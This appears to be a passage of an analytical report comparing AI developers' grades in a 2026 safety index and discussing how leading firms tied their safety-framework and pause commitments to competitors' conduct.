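Companies that build AI models compete more directly, and reviewers regularly compare their safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger control of advanced AI, publishes one such comparison, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine developers using evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to 3 June 2026. The table gives the overall results on the US university grading scale, where 4 is an A and 0 is an F.

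| Developer | Score | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Full safety framework published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

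The developers of the strongest public models received the three highest grades. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI, which combines many ability tests into one index, reported that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied for first. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, gave Anthropic's model 65 that month and Meta's Muse Wonder 44. Among AI developers, leaders in capability appear more careful than laggards, at least on paper.

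Part of the difference reflects what the index measures. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, and a developer that runs good tests without publishing them would score badly. The largest companies can also afford bigger safety teams. The Future of Life Institute says that ratings for the Chinese developers, which publish no safety frameworks, largely reflect China's regulations. Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which regulates AI safety more than most places.

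The relationship between how advanced a firm is and how careful it is also isn't consistent. xAI, founded in 2023, caught up very quickly, and its Grok 4 took first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking when it was released in July 2025. That winter, xAI still had only a D for safety, and the reviewers now find no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team. Such a company might neglect safety because it is in a hurry to catch up, or because its owner gives safety a low priority whatever its rivals do.

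Changes since the winter edition are more useful here than the grades because they compare each company with its own past. xAI and DeepSeek fell from a D, which covers scores from 1.0 up to 1.3, to Future of Life Institute scores of 0.65 and 0.47, so xAI lost at least 0.35 points and DeepSeek at least 0.53. OpenAI's grade also fell, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the boundary for a C+, so the drop may have been tiny. Meta, which trails the three leaders, rose from a D to a D+ and from sixth place to fourth.

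Trailing developers therefore moved in both directions. The panel and the evidence it considered may also have changed between editions, and a new release can make a company's older safety tests outdated. Even the leaders' grades are poor. On existential safety, which covers plans to prevent a catastrophe from very advanced AI, no company scored above a D+ and six received an F.

### Promises that depend on rivals

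The clearest cases of developers tying their caution to what competitors do come from the leading firms. A safety framework is a document that sets out the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and the safeguards it will require before going further. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its version, the Preparedness Framework, that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

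OpenAI reasoned that such a release would make the world more dangerous and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. If a rival's model already gives anyone detailed help with a cyberattack, refusing the same request protects fewer people. Under the framework, OpenAI can make an adjustment only if it confirms that the risks have changed, announces the adjustment publicly, judges that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

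Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's general commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The first version had made an exception for an extreme emergency involving a reckless actor. In a footnote to the second, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold of dangerous ability without equivalent measures. Anthropic argued for the 2026 change on the grounds that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may be less safe. It still promised to delay development if it judged that it was leading the race and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant.

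That condition closely resembles the race models in which a leader becomes safer as its lead grows. It also means the promise constrains the company most when it is least worried about being overtaken. In a close race, each developer can truthfully say that it has no clear lead, so none has to stop.

Critics and defenders disagree mainly about what a pause by one company would achieve. Defenders think the others would carry on, so the pausing company would lose influence over the technology without making it safer. Critics reply that a credible pause would pressure rivals and governments, and that a commitment means little if the company can drop it when it becomes burdensome. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described the changes as a "moving goalpost" and recommended that Anthropic reverse its decision.

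Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, according to the index, and some of the four companies cited what competitors might do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have replaced it with a durable one.

These four companies have the four highest safety grades, so weakening their promises does not make them the least careful. A company can only weaken a promise it has already made, and DeepSeek had no published framework to revise. A developer that drops two of its ten safety rules still has eight, but counting only broken promises would make it look worse than a developer that has never had more than one rule.

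OpenAI changed its framework about three weeks after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro topped a popular public ranking of chatbots, and Anthropic was one of three companies competing closely for the lead when it changed its policy. These look like decisions by near-equals, as the theory of close races would predict, rather than by firms far behind. But the companies were also seeking investment and customers, and a pause would have been expensive even without rivals. Competition may have been the real reason for the changes, or the companies may have cited it because it sounded better than cost.

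A company that permits itself to lower its standards may not have lowered them. OpenAI's clause would matter most if OpenAI released a model with weaker safeguards and named a rival's release as the reason. The effect of Anthropic's change is harder to observe, because there is no record of a pause that the company no longer has to make.
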